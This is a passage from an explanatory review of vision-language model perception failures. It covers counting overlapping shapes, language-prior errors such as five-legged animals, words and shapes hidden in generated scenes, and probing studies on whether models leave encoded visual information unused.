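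If they are right, models should do worst on the pictures that take people longest. The researchers used three kinds of task to compare people's response times with the accuracy of models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL.

The first task was to find the odd one out among six geometric figures. Five followed a rule, such as two lines being parallel, and the sixth broke it. The task used 37 rules of varying complexity, with 100 trials for each. Models tended to do worse on the rules that took people longer, with a correlation of −0.73.

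For the counting task, the researchers drew one to eight irregular shapes, either apart or with neighbours overlapping by 60% to 80%, and either all in one colour or each in its own. As the number of shapes increased, people became slower and models less accurate (a correlation of −0.97). Overlap greatly reduced the models' accuracy. It also slowed people down and made them slightly less accurate, which is another reason to doubt that people would score exactly 100% on BlindTest's rings. Giving each overlapping shape its own colour improved the models' accuracy but did not significantly change people's speed or accuracy.

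In the third task, the models had to judge whether two letter-like shapes, shown at different angles, were the same or mirror images. People take longer to answer as the angle between the shapes increases, apparently because they mentally rotate one until it lines up with the other. The models' accuracy dropped as the angle grew, especially beyond 75 degrees. For angles up to 90 degrees, the correlation between people's response times and model accuracy was −0.88.

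Correlations like these cannot establish the cause. People take longer on hard problems of every kind, and models could fail on the same problems for unrelated reasons. In the geometry task, people and models also tended to make errors on the same rules (a correlation of 0.75), as one would expect if some rules were simply harder.

Budny and colleagues therefore tested whether step-by-step processing would help. Reasoning in text should help only when the model can refer to each object in words, and this is largely what they found. Models trained to reason reached 99.7% on separate, differently coloured shapes but did not improve significantly on overlapping shapes. OpenAI's o3 could also use tools to crop and rotate the image. With these tools it counted separate shapes perfectly, whether or not they had different colours, and was nearly perfect on the rotated letters. It was still no better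 at counting overlapping shapes.

The researchers call this causal evidence for their account. It is good evidence that an extra step can make up for a weakness, but less clear evidence of what the weakness was, because a tool that rotates a letter does the hard part of the task for the model. Neither remedy worked on the overlapping shapes, which are the most important case for the theory. The researchers reply that cropping cannot isolate a shape that lies partly on top of another, and that models need a way to shift attention within the image without relying on words or cropping. This was still a proposal in 2025, although they note that Molmo, an open model trained to point at objects one after another, had become better at counting.

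The two accounts are compatible. People usually prevent interference by attending to one object at a time, so a model without that ability should make binding errors. The accounts differ on why varied colours help. Campbell and colleagues attribute the benefit to less interference between the objects' features, while Budny and colleagues think that colours let the model name the objects in its text. Both groups told the models to describe the picture before counting, so their experiments cannot show which explanation is right. The BlindTest grids are also consistent with the second explanation, since a different word in each cell gives a model something to list.

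Neither account explains every failure. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made mistakes even with two or three nested squares, well below the number of shapes at which Campbell and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed. These mistakes came from how the squares were arranged rather than how many there were.

### Five-legged animals

Gemini answers "five" for almost any set of overlapping rings. This is a different type of counting error, caused by a language prior, an expectation learned from text or typical images that can override what a particular image shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called VLMBias to measure this kind of error.

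One part of the test used an image generator to draw familiar animals from the side and then add a leg to each. The 91 images that passed a manual check showed 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini each answered the neutral question "How many legs does this animal have?" On average they were right 2.12% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got every one wrong.

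For the other parts, the researchers made similar changes, such as adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, removing stars from flags, taking pieces off a chessboard in its starting position and adding rows to a Sudoku grid. The models' accuracy averaged 17.05% across all seven subjects, but they answered every question correctly on a set of unaltered pictures.

That perfect score confirms that the models recognised the animals and knew the usual number of legs. It doesn't prove that they could count the ordinary legs, because a model can answer "four" for a puma without counting. To identify errors caused by knowing the usual number, Vo and colleagues wrote down the expected wrong answer for each picture in advance and measured how often the models gave it. They call this the bias rate, and it was 75.70%.

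The bias rate distinguishes this error from losing track of the count. Suppose two models are each shown a five-legged dog ten times. One loses track of the legs and answers sometimes four, sometimes five and sometimes six. The other answers four every time. Both models' wrong answers are off by one, but the second model's always match the usual number of legs on a dog. Errors like the second model's also occur with very small numbers, such as the legs on a three-legged chicken. People can subitize three objects, and the models in Campbell and colleagues' experiment counted that many accurately.

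The two errors respond to different changes in the picture. Extra space between BlindTest's rings helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been losing track, but did little for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which kept answering five, the number in the Olympic logo. On VLMBias, removing the background to make the subject less recognisable raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the bias rate from 75.70% to 35.12%. The bias rate fell about twice as much as accuracy rose, so with the prior weakened, many answers changed from the expected mistake to an ordinary miscount. Conversely, writing the subject's name on the image, for instance "Adidas", lowered accuracy by two to six points.

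A model can also form an expectation from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids of dice-like cells in which the number of dots followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The researchers had just invented these patterns, so no model could have learned them from the internet. Accuracy on the odd cell was only 22.44%, and more than half of the wrong answers gave the number that would have fit the pattern. So VLMBias partly measures a tendency to continue a pattern, whether the pattern comes from training or from the image.

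Telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image helped very little. Accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning to a peak of about 40% on some of the questions, then declined. Longer reasoning may not have caused the decline, because models may reason longest about the questions they find hardest. o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36.1% of the questions. o4-mini could use tools to crop or enlarge the image but did so for only 29.66% of the questions, and having the tools raised its accuracy by just 1.9 points. Familiar animals apparently did not prompt the models to look more closely, which they would need to do to benefit from reasoning or tools.

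Training models to count helped more. Models such as Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B averaged 36.02%, about twice the score of the five general models, and had less than half their bias rate. In the two open families that the researchers examined, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, larger models tended to do worse and gave the expected wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. The larger models may have learned more about the usual number of legs without getting better at counting the legs in an image, but two families are too few to establish a rule.

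Vo and colleagues tested people in a small, timed online survey. Scores ranged from about 45% to 96%, far above the models' average. The low end shows that people also miss some of these changes when rushed.

Unlike BlindTest, which asks about lines, rings and grids, VLMBias was still difficult for several leading models in early 2026. It tests models on altered versions of familiar things. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* lists Seed2.0 Pro at 98.6% on BlindTest and 77.4% on VLMBias. GPT-5.2 scored 84.2% on BlindTest but only 28.0% on VLMBias, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 50.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.4%.

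## Shapes and words hidden in scenes, 2024 to 2025

In BlindTest and VLMBias, everything a model had to count was in plain view. Other researchers tested models on pictures more like the park bench, where the model has to find a shape or word hidden in a scene. Making such pictures once took an artist considerable skill, but by 2024 anyone with an image generator could make thousands of them.

### How a generator hides a shape

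Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in steps until they have a picture that fits a written description. The description gives little control over where things go in the picture. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, an additional network that steers the generator with a second input, such as a drawing of edges or a human pose. ControlNet leaves the original generator unchanged and reuses its layers to learn how the picture should follow this input.

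QR Code Monster, a version of ControlNet, makes decorative QR codes, according to OpenVINO's documentation. A phone reads a QR code from its light and dark squares, so the generator has to keep those in place while turning them into something attractive. The same tool accepts any black-and-white picture. Given the word "POLO" in white on black and a request for a mountain lake, the generator can put snow, cloud and sunlit water where the letters are, and forest and shadow everywhere else. Each object fits the landscape, and the light and dark areas together spell the word.

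The researcher picks a strength setting that controls how closely the scene follows the supplied picture. If the strength is too low, nobody can see the word, and if it is too high, the word looks painted on. How easy the final image is for people therefore depends on this setting.

These images became popular in September 2023, after a user called Ugleh posted a medieval village laid out in a spiral. According to TechSpot's *Trippy AI-generated geometric villages attract plenty of praise*, a follow-up image got almost seven million views on X. The journalist Max Read explained that users make the images by uploading a reference image, such as a spiral, along with their description. The technique can also be used to hide hateful images, which Chen and Soydaner (2026) study in *Now You See the Hate*. It appeals to researchers mainly because they supply the shape and therefore know the correct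 answer for every picture.

### Objects, logos and icons made of scenery

Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used ControlNet to build IllusionBench, which has more than 32,000 pictures of shapes hidden in scenes. They combined each shape with 11 kinds of scene, including an ocean, a museum and Times Square, and generated every combination at several strengths. For example, 48 object shapes in 11 scenes at 13 strengths make 6,864 pictures.

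They then tested 14 vision-language models. The prompt explained that elements of the background formed a shape, and it asked for one word from a list of all the possible shapes and scenes. The researchers had first checked which of the plain black-and-white shapes each model could name, so that a model would not lose points for being unfamiliar with a brand. Hemmat and colleagues give these scores on the project's website:

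| Hidden shape | Pictures | People | Gemini Flash | GPT-4o | Twelve open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday object (16 classes) | 6,864 | 95.6% | 31.54% | 35.10% | 10.83% to 26.56% |
| Logo (21 brands) | 5,577 | 97.17% | 33.99% | 21.96% | 15.33% to 26.94% |
| Icon (6 categories, such as animals) | 20,064 | 96.8% | 27.35% | 21.37% | 1.09% to 15.63% |

On icons, all twelve open models scored below the roughly 17% expected from picking one of the six categories at random. This is probably because the list of choices also contained the names of the scenes. Nearly every model did better when the researchers asked for the scene instead of the shape, so the models often seem to have answered "ocean" or "city" even when asked about the shape.

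All 14 models scored above 30% on the older kind of picture, in which a single texture covers an object, like the cat with an elephant's skin. But the stronger shape bias of newer models did not carry over to IllusionBench, where the shapes are made of separate things: boats, houses and trees. A model can recognise and name each of these, whereas in the older pictures only the texture competes with the shape.

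The human scores come from volunteers (60 according to the main text, 106 according to the appendix) who each labelled about 80 pictures. Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with the models', because the volunteers first saw worked examples and passed a ten-picture test. The scores still show that most of the shapes are visible to people who know what kind of thing to look for.

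If the missing examples explained the gap, giving models some examples should have narrowed it. Hemmat and colleagues showed five open models up to eight labelled pictures before the question and found no consistent improvement. LLaVA's score did jump to 97.9% when it saw a single example with the same hidden shape as the test picture, but the researchers concluded that the model was copying the example's label.

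Retraining the vision encoder worked much better. The researchers trained a version of CLIP on five kinds of scene, such as forests and sand dunes, and tested it on six others, such as cities and underwater views, using different drawings of the same 16 classes. When they trained only the final layer, the best method averaged 22.36%. When they retrained the whole encoder, the best method reached 73.00%. CLIP could therefore learn to recognise these shapes, even in unfamiliar scenes. Its ordinary training on captioned images had apparently not taught it to, perhaps because captions describe objects such as boats and houses far more often than the outline they form together.

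### Blurring the picture

Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory VQA*, tested a remedy that needs no retraining. They hid digits, clothing, animals and written characters in scenes, then applied a low-pass filter to the pictures before showing them to the models. The filter improved the models' scores considerably. The open model BLIP-2 did better than people on the hidden animals with the filtered pictures, although the human scores came from only a tenth of the images.

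Much newer models also benefit. Peng and colleagues tested several on the hidden text from this collection and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words of the correct answer. A blank answer gives a rate of 100, and extra words can push the rate higher.

| Model | Word error rate, original | Word error rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 119.60 | 65.27 |
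| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 190.13 | 70.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 166.50 | 83.53 |

On the original pictures, all three models scored worse than a blank answer would have. Filtering the pictures helped them read some of the hidden words, but they still made at least 65 errors for every 100 words.

### Shrinking the picture

Li and colleagues shrank the pictures instead, and reported the largest improvement of the period. Their collection, HC-Bench, contains 112 images, half of which hide a word, in Latin letters or in other scripts such as Chinese, and half an object such as a face, an animal or a vehicle. Some of the hidden content is common ("dog", a bed) and some is rare ("saccharine", Cologne cathedral). Li and colleagues presented HC-Bench in 2025 as the first benchmark for hidden content, although IllusionBench and Illusory VQA had appeared the year before. The "IllusionBench" they cite is *IllusionBench+*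 (2025), a different collection.

The researchers made the pictures with QR Code Monster at strengths between 1.2 and 1.4. They judged the hidden content invisible to people below that range, and the pictures looked unnatural above it.

They tested eleven models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model failed the first question, a follow-up gave away the answer, for instance by asking whether the word "POLO" was in the picture. A model that said yes to everything would have scored 100% on the follow-up. Instead, the models nearly always denied that the word or object was there. The highest score after a hint was 5.36% on text and 10.71% on objects, or three and six pictures out of 56. (The abstract gives a range of 0 to 5.36%, which leaves out the best hinted scores on objects.)

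Giving the models worked examples did not help, and neither did telling them to zoom out or adjust the contrast. Those instructions usually reach only the language model.

The researchers then reduced the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, keeping their proportions, and asked again. Six of the eleven models illustrate the results:

| Model | Text, original | Text, after hint | Text, shrunk | Objects, original | Objects, after hint | Objects, shrunk |
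|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 1.78% | 98.21% | 0% | 3.57% | 100% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% | 96.43% | 0% | 10.71% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 1.78% | 5.36% | 100% | 1.78% | 3.57% | 100% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 0% | 0% | 94.64% | 0% | 0% | 91.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 91.07% | 0% | 0% | 98.21% |

Every model scored at least 91.07% on the shrunken pictures, up from almost zero. The abstract's figure of more than 99% overstates the results, since the eleven scores on text average about 97%.

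It may also be misleading. The two people who later tried the text images recovered little more than a third of the words. When Peng and colleagues retested HC-Bench's text images at one-eighth scale in October 2026, the best of the newer models read only 33.9%. It would be odd for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023, to read nearly three times as many hidden words as people or the best models of 2026.

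The follow-up question is one possible explanation. Li and colleagues write that a model received the hint whenever it failed the direct question, and they report a single score for the shrunken pictures. If that score includes answers given after the hint, a model only had to confirm that "saccharine" was there, which is far easier than reading it. Shrinking must still have had some effect, because models almost never answered yes when given the same hint about the full-size pictures. But a fair test would also need false hints, to measure how often a model confirms a word that isn't there.

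### What shrinking changes

Li and colleagues think vision-language models fail because they concentrate on a scene's meaning and local textures, and so give too little weight to its coarse form. When the image is at full size, the features for bricks, leaves and water occupy most of the model's attention and mask the hidden word.

As evidence, they counted visual features that were nearly identical to others in the same picture, and found about 1,000 in the large pictures and about 10 in the small ones. But a smaller picture has fewer features of every kind. If an encoder uses 16-pixel patches, a picture 64 pixels wide has only 16 patches, so it could not contain 1,000 repeats. The share of features that repeat would be more informative than the number.

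The experiment cannot show whether shrinking the picture helps by removing texture or by spreading each letter over fewer tokens. It may also help through contrast, because the difference between the letters and their surroundings may be the strongest contrast left in the small copy.

The researchers also simulated squinting, which could have helped decide between these explanations. They lowered the brightness and raised the contrast by various amounts. In a separate attempt, they combined edge detection, colour segmentation and automatic contrast adjustment. Almost every attempt failed, and they concluded that squinting does not help models.

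That conclusion doesn't follow, because none of these adjustments blurs the image as squinting does. Changing the overall brightness or contrast leaves the texture just as sharp. Edge detection does nearly the opposite of squinting, since it traces the outline of every leaf and brick and discards the gradual changes in brightness that form the letters. The researchers also tried all of this on only one picture, which hid the words "New York", and used the same picture to choose the range of 32 to 128 pixels.

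The filter in Illusory VQA is a better substitute for squinting than shrinking the picture, because it blurs the picture without making it smaller, so a model can receive the same number of tokens. Models did better with the filtered pictures, so texture is probably part of the problem. How much the number of tokens matters is still unclear. In 2026, Peng and colleagues designed experiments to separate the possible causes.

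### Damaged characters in plain view

*Visible Yet Unreadable* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses damaged characters on a plain background instead of hiding them in a scene. The researchers took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters in half horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined halves of different characters. They also took 100 eight-letter English words, printed the first four letters in red and the last four in green, and laid one half on top of the other. For example, "hardware" becomes a red "hard" overlapping a green "ware".

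Ten native speakers read the words and idioms with a reported accuracy of 100%. Of nine models, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the idioms, getting 5.2% exactly right when the prompt explained how the characters had been made. GPT-5 did best on the English words, at 20%. The explanation helped a little with the English words but did not consistently help with the idioms.

The models recovered some fragments. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, never identified a complete idiom, but its answers had an average similarity of 24.4% to the correct ones, about what it would score by getting one character in four right each time. Among the English words, no model read "hardware", "checksum" or "decoding", while 55.6% of the attempts at "keyboard" succeeded. The researchers suggest that models do better when fewer strokes overlap. People reported no meaningful difference in difficulty between the words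 that were hard for models and those that were easy for them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' lack of knowledge about how writing is structured. They argue that people expect writing to consist of parts that combine according to rules, and use those rules to repair what is damaged. The idioms fit this explanation, because a reader who knows the language can guess a whole idiom from a few pieces. But the experiment does not test it against simpler explanations, such as the possibility that the models may never have seen text damaged in this way. The researchers also told the models to answer the English questions with "no explanation or thinking", so GPT-5's 20% may underestimate what it could do with time to work out the letters.

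Their tests with overlaid words measure a different ability from HC-Bench's hidden-word pictures, although people can read the text in both and models can't. In HC-Bench, the letters are complete but hard to notice, because every part of them also looks like part of the scene. Once people notice the word, they can read it easily. With the overlaid words, anyone can see where the text is, but it is hard to tell which strokes belong to which letter. That makes the task closer to BlindTest's overlapping rings than to the hidden words.

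The remedies differ too. Blurring or shrinking a landscape can bring out the word hidden in it, but it would only smear the strokes of "hard" and "ware" together. Separating the red from the green would make "hardware" easy to read, but it wouldn't help with white ornaments on a pink bench. Neither treatment would help with the spliced idioms, because neither puts the halves of a character back together.

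## Where the visual information is lost, 2024 to 2026

Blurring a landscape or moving rings apart can correct a model's answer, but it doesn't show which part of the model failed. Suppose a model outputs "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has. The encoder may not have recorded the fifth leg. The encoder's features may have included the leg, but the language model may not have found or used it. Or the language model's prior that dogs have four legs may have overridden the features.

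To help separate these cases, researchers can check whether a simple classifier can recover the answer from the image features and what the model answers when the picture changes.

| Cause of the error | Classifier on the image features | The model's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder did not record the fact | Does no better than guessing | No fixed pattern, or a default answer |
| The features contain the fact, but the model does not use it | Usually correct | No fixed pattern, or a default answer |
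| A language prior overrides the features | Usually correct | The expected answer, even after the picture changes |

Neither observation is enough alone, because a model can also rely on prior knowledge when visual information is missing. A model whose encoder missed the fifth leg will probably answer "four" too. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and altered versions of them. Many models kept the same answer when the visual evidence changed, so a high score on the familiar versions may come from memory.

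### What a linear probe measures

The usual classifier for this purpose is a linear probe. For the BlindTest question of whether two discs overlap, the encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. The probe learns a weight for each number, plus a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means "overlap". The researchers fit the weights on labelled pictures and test the probe on new ones. A weighted sum can do little visual processing, so if the probe succeeds, the features probably contained the answer in an accessible form.

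Even if a probe can recover the information from the features, the full model may not be able to use it. The probe is trained on many labelled examples of a single question, while the language model has to interpret a question in words and work out which information in the features is relevant.

A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up, or it may have disappeared when the researchers averaged the patches. A probe can also succeed through a shortcut. For example, overlapping discs cover less of the page than separate discs of the same size, so a probe for overlap might partly measure the covered area.

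Controls can expose some shortcuts. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares its probes with probes trained on shuffled labels. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) retrained their probes on a language model with random weights.

### Probing discs and crossing lines

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues probed two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5 with 4.2 billion, on what they considered the simplest BlindTest tasks. They generated 11,100 pictures of two discs and 6,300 of two bent lines, averaged each picture's patch features into one list of numbers, and probed these features before and after the connecting network. Each cell below gives the two models' scores in the same order.

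| Task | Chance | Probe before connecting network | Probe after connecting network | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count line crossings (0 to 2) | 33.33% | 99.47%, 100% | 99.58%, 100% | 33.14%, 37.78% |
| Decide whether two discs overlap or touch | 50.00% | 99.82%, 100% | 99.73%, 100% | 73.21%, 83.63% |

The full models did little or no better than guessing on line crossings, although a weighted sum of their encoders' output almost always gave the right answer. The information was also still present in the connecting network's output.

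The researchers also varied the discs they trained the probes on. Probes trained on discs with a gap or overlap of only 5% of their width were perfect on discs that were further apart or overlapped more. Probes trained on those easier pictures did poorly on the close ones. If most of a language model's training pictures show objects that are clearly apart or clearly overlapping, it may likewise learn a rule that fails when the gap is small.

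These probes cover only two tasks. They don't show that the features distinguish eight interlocking rings from nine, or contain the route of a subway line.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence that the language model is at fault. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision does much better than the 0.5-billion version at naming a circled letter and counting spaced-out shapes, although both started with the same 400-million-parameter encoder. But multimodal training also adjusts the encoder, so the two encoders may no longer be identical, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model.

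### The encoder with and without its language model

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which is unrelated to the IllusionBench paper of the same name. They used models that each connect one of four encoders to the same language model, Vicuna. Only the network connecting the encoder to Vicuna was trained to link them, so each encoder produced the same features with or without the language model.

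Their tests of the encoder also needed no training, except for the depth task, which required an extra trained component. In three of the six tasks, a dot marks a point in one picture, such as an animal's left leg, and the model must choose the matching point from four in another picture. To answer from the encoder alone, the researchers chose the point whose features were most similar to those at the marked point.

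The results below are for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images but no text. The last column shows the full model's score with a blank image in place of the picture.

| Task | Chance | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match a point after a change of light or viewpoint | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
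| Match parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Choose the nearer object | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Choose the picture in the same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the picture of a different object | 25% to 33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

With this encoder, the model never scored more than 8.4 points higher with the picture than with a blank one, and on two tasks it scored lower. When the researchers tested the four encoders alone, DINOv2 was the best on five of the six tasks, but it never produced the best full model. A developer who chose an encoder by the full model's score would therefore have rejected the one with the most useful features for these tasks.

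Fu and colleagues considered three explanations. One was that the information deteriorates on its way through the model, but it mostly did not. The matching method still worked on the features in the connecting network and in the language model's layers, although accuracy sometimes fell sharply in the last layer. Another explanation was poor prompts, but training up to ten extra prompt vectors on 1,000 examples of each task improved the scores only slightly.

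The remaining possible cause was how the language model used the features. On most tasks, training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the connecting network. The 3D-object task was an exception, with much smaller gains. After training, the language model attended more to the marked points.

The untrained models also tended to choose the same letters with or without the picture. The researchers measured this using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often a model gave each answer and how often that answer was correct. If A, B, C and D are each correct a quarter of the time and a model always answers A, the distance is (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.75. For matching object parts, training the language model cut the distance from 0.337 to 0.078.

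Fu and colleagues call this a language prior, but unlike the expectation that a dog has four legs, a preference for the letter A has nothing to do with the picture's subject. The model may default to A because it can't read the features, in which case the prior is a result of the failure rather than its cause.

### Inside the language model

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined visual tokens after they enter the language model. At each layer, the model stores a "value" for every visual token, which is the information that later tokens receive when they attend to it. When the question comes after the picture, as it usually does, it cannot affect these values, so they show what the model has extracted from the picture before processing the question.

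In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the values became more useful for outlining objects up to about layer 15, roughly halfway through the model, and much less useful after that. For matching points between pictures, the improvement came at layers 7 to 10. The best values beat the connecting network's output on all six tests. On matching object parts, for example, they scored 46.1, compared with 36.9 for the connecting network's output. This comparison favours the language model, because the researchers took the best result from all its layers and attention heads.

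The encoder apparently lost some visual information during multimodal training. The original encoder, SigLIP, beat the adjusted version on all six tests, and on three of them even the best values inside the language model did not match it. However, the researchers measured the adjusted version's output after it had passed through the connecting network, so that network may have caused part of the loss.

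Liu and colleagues then asked how often the values gave the right answer when the full model gave a wrong one. The last column below shows those cases as a share of all the model's errors.

| Task | Full model correct | Full model wrong, values correct | Share of errors with correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match object parts | 36.0% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Choose the same art style | 53.8% | 33.3% | 72% |
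| Choose the most similar picture | 79.3% | 18.5% | 89% |

The art and similarity questions have two options, so random guessing would correctly answer about half of those the full model got wrong. The values did clearly better than that. Object-part questions have four options, and the values correctly answered 12% of those the full model got wrong, below the 25% expected from guessing. The values mostly failed on the same pictures as the full model, so this test gives little reason to blame most of the object-part errors on unused information.

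Two interventions gave more direct evidence. One blocked attention, in the last ten layers, to visual tokens whose keys (the labels that attention uses to select them) were nearly the same for every picture. This raised the score on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, from 78.1 to 81.2, so the language model had been taking in information from the image that made its answers worse.

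The researchers also put a relevant description before the picture, which lets the visual tokens inside the language model change in response to the text. The score for outlining things in night-time highway scenes rose from 63.4 to 68.2, but the gain on the other tasks was less than one point. An instruction to squint that came before the picture might therefore have some effect inside the language model, though not in the encoder.

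*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that models can fail to use visual information they have because they depend on language, even for comparing pictures. Models were much better at matching things they could name than things they couldn't, although probes found enough information in their features to match both. Teaching the models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better, and they then seemed to compare the shapes without first turning them into words.

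Models may also make errors because they attend to the wrong part of a picture, but this can't explain every error. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) found that models often attend to the right part and still answer incorrectly. Highlighting that part improved accuracy in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without further training.

There is also evidence that language models can make up for weak visual features. In 2025, researchers switched off some of the attention in three models with CLIP encoders. The language model could usually get information about meaning directly from CLIP's features, and when those features carried less context, it could largely compensate. This is compatible with Fu and colleagues' results, because an object's identity can usually be put into words, while their matching tasks depend on exact points and visual resemblances that are hard to describe.

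### How many errors come from unused information

A probe that works on most pictures doesn't show what happened on the ones the model got wrong. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated what happened in such errors for questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" They call an error a representation failure if the model's internal features lack the evidence for the correct answer. They call it a utilisation failure if the features contain the evidence but the model doesn't use it successfully, even if a language prior caused the error.

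They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 photographs, with 11 possible colours, 15 materials and five shapes. Their probe, VELens, works in steps:

1. At each layer of the language model, it converts every visual token inside the object's outline into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary.
2. If the object is yellow, it calculates the share of words for other colours that rank below "yellow".
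3. It averages this share over the object's tokens, which gives one score per layer.
4. A small classifier uses the scores from all layers to decide whether the features support "yellow".

A second probe checks whether the features also identify the object. An error counts as a utilisation failure only if both probes find evidence.

Because the probes make mistakes, the researchers also calculated limits on the true share. They made two altered versions of each picture, one with noise over the object and one with everything except the object blurred. Among the model's errors, the limits are:

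1 − none(original) / none(noisy) ≤ utilisation share ≤ found(original) / found(blurred surroundings)

Here "none" is the share of errors for which the probes find no evidence, and "found" is the share for which they do. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the probes find no evidence in 20 of the original pictures and 80 of the noisy ones. The method therefore assumes that when evidence is missing from an original picture, the probes will find none at least 80% of the time. Evidence was then missing from at most 25 of the original pictures (20 ÷ 0.8), so at least 75 of the errors were utilisation failures.

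The table gives the results and the attribute probe's accuracy, which is the chance that the probe scores a correct attribute higher than an incorrect one. An accuracy of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Estimated share of utilisation failures | Lower limit | Probe accuracy, colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 77.5% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 61.0% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

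Utilisation failures were the most common kind for all three attributes. The upper limit was less informative because blurring the surroundings hardly changed how often the probes found evidence.

The lower limit depends on an assumption that could fail if the probes rely on associations. A model that recognises a banana may rank "yellow" highly even if its features contain nothing about this banana's colour, so the probe would show evidence that isn't there. Noise over the banana would remove this association too, because it hides what the object is as well as its colour. The probe would then seem more reliable than it is on the original picture, and the true share could be below the limit.

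The probe also receives the object's outline, while the model has to locate the object without it. "Unused" therefore includes cases in which the model attended to the wrong part of the image.

Veikherman and colleagues tested their diagnosis by increasing attention from text tokens to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of those where they had not. It also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong. The gap between the two correction rates supports the distinction, but about three quarters of the supposed utilisation failures remained. Either the extra attention was not enough to make the evidence usable, or the probes had overestimated how much evidence there was.

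The method does not yet cover counting or relations between objects. To count several cars, a model must not only find evidence for each one but also keep them separate and count each once. So the 84.4% and 70.0% figures cannot be applied to BlindTest's rings. A small patch can show that a table is red or wooden, but judging whether it is round requires its whole outline. The lower accuracy for shape therefore also matters for hidden words, because recognizing a letter made of ornaments requires the letter's whole outline too.

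### What image training does to the language model

Training on images might help a language model solve visual problems in text if the model learned to form something like a mental picture. Singh, He and Linzen tested this with short computer programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line. The lines appear in random order, and the model must count each kind of shape from either the code or the finished picture. They compared Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo with Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, their versions also trained on images.

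The image-trained models did far better with the picture than with the code. Given only the code, they did about as well as the text-only originals, with or without worked examples and written reasoning. Probes for the number of shapes did better than the random-weight control, but they were also no more accurate for the image-trained models than for the originals.

The researchers then trained a model to produce, from the code alone, the same internal features it would produce from the picture. The training included no counting questions or answers, but the model became better at counting shapes from code, even in drawings more complex than those it had trained on. The model could therefore have gained more from images than it did in ordinary training.

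These models could count the shapes when shown them, so this failure is different from not using an image. But it suggests that learning to answer questions about pictures can leave much of how the language model works unchanged. That would help explain how a model can receive useful visual features without processing them the way people process what they see.

### From small open models to the leading ones

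Probing requires access to a model's internal features, which companies do not normally provide for their closed models. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues argue that if the encoders of very small models contain enough information for two BlindTest tasks, those of larger and commercial models probably do too. This inference is reasonable for discs and crossing lines, and similar findings across different designs support it. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) probed four open models on judging a surface's slant from its texture, and placed the problem where the language model reads the features rather than in the encoder.

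Closed models can show the same behaviour. In *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 did not do significantly better than chance at judging which object was nearer from simple cues such as relative size. But a wrong answer alone does not show whether the model lacked the visual information or failed to use it. Researchers can replace or alter the picture to look for a language prior in a closed model, but they have no equally direct way to test what its encoder captured.

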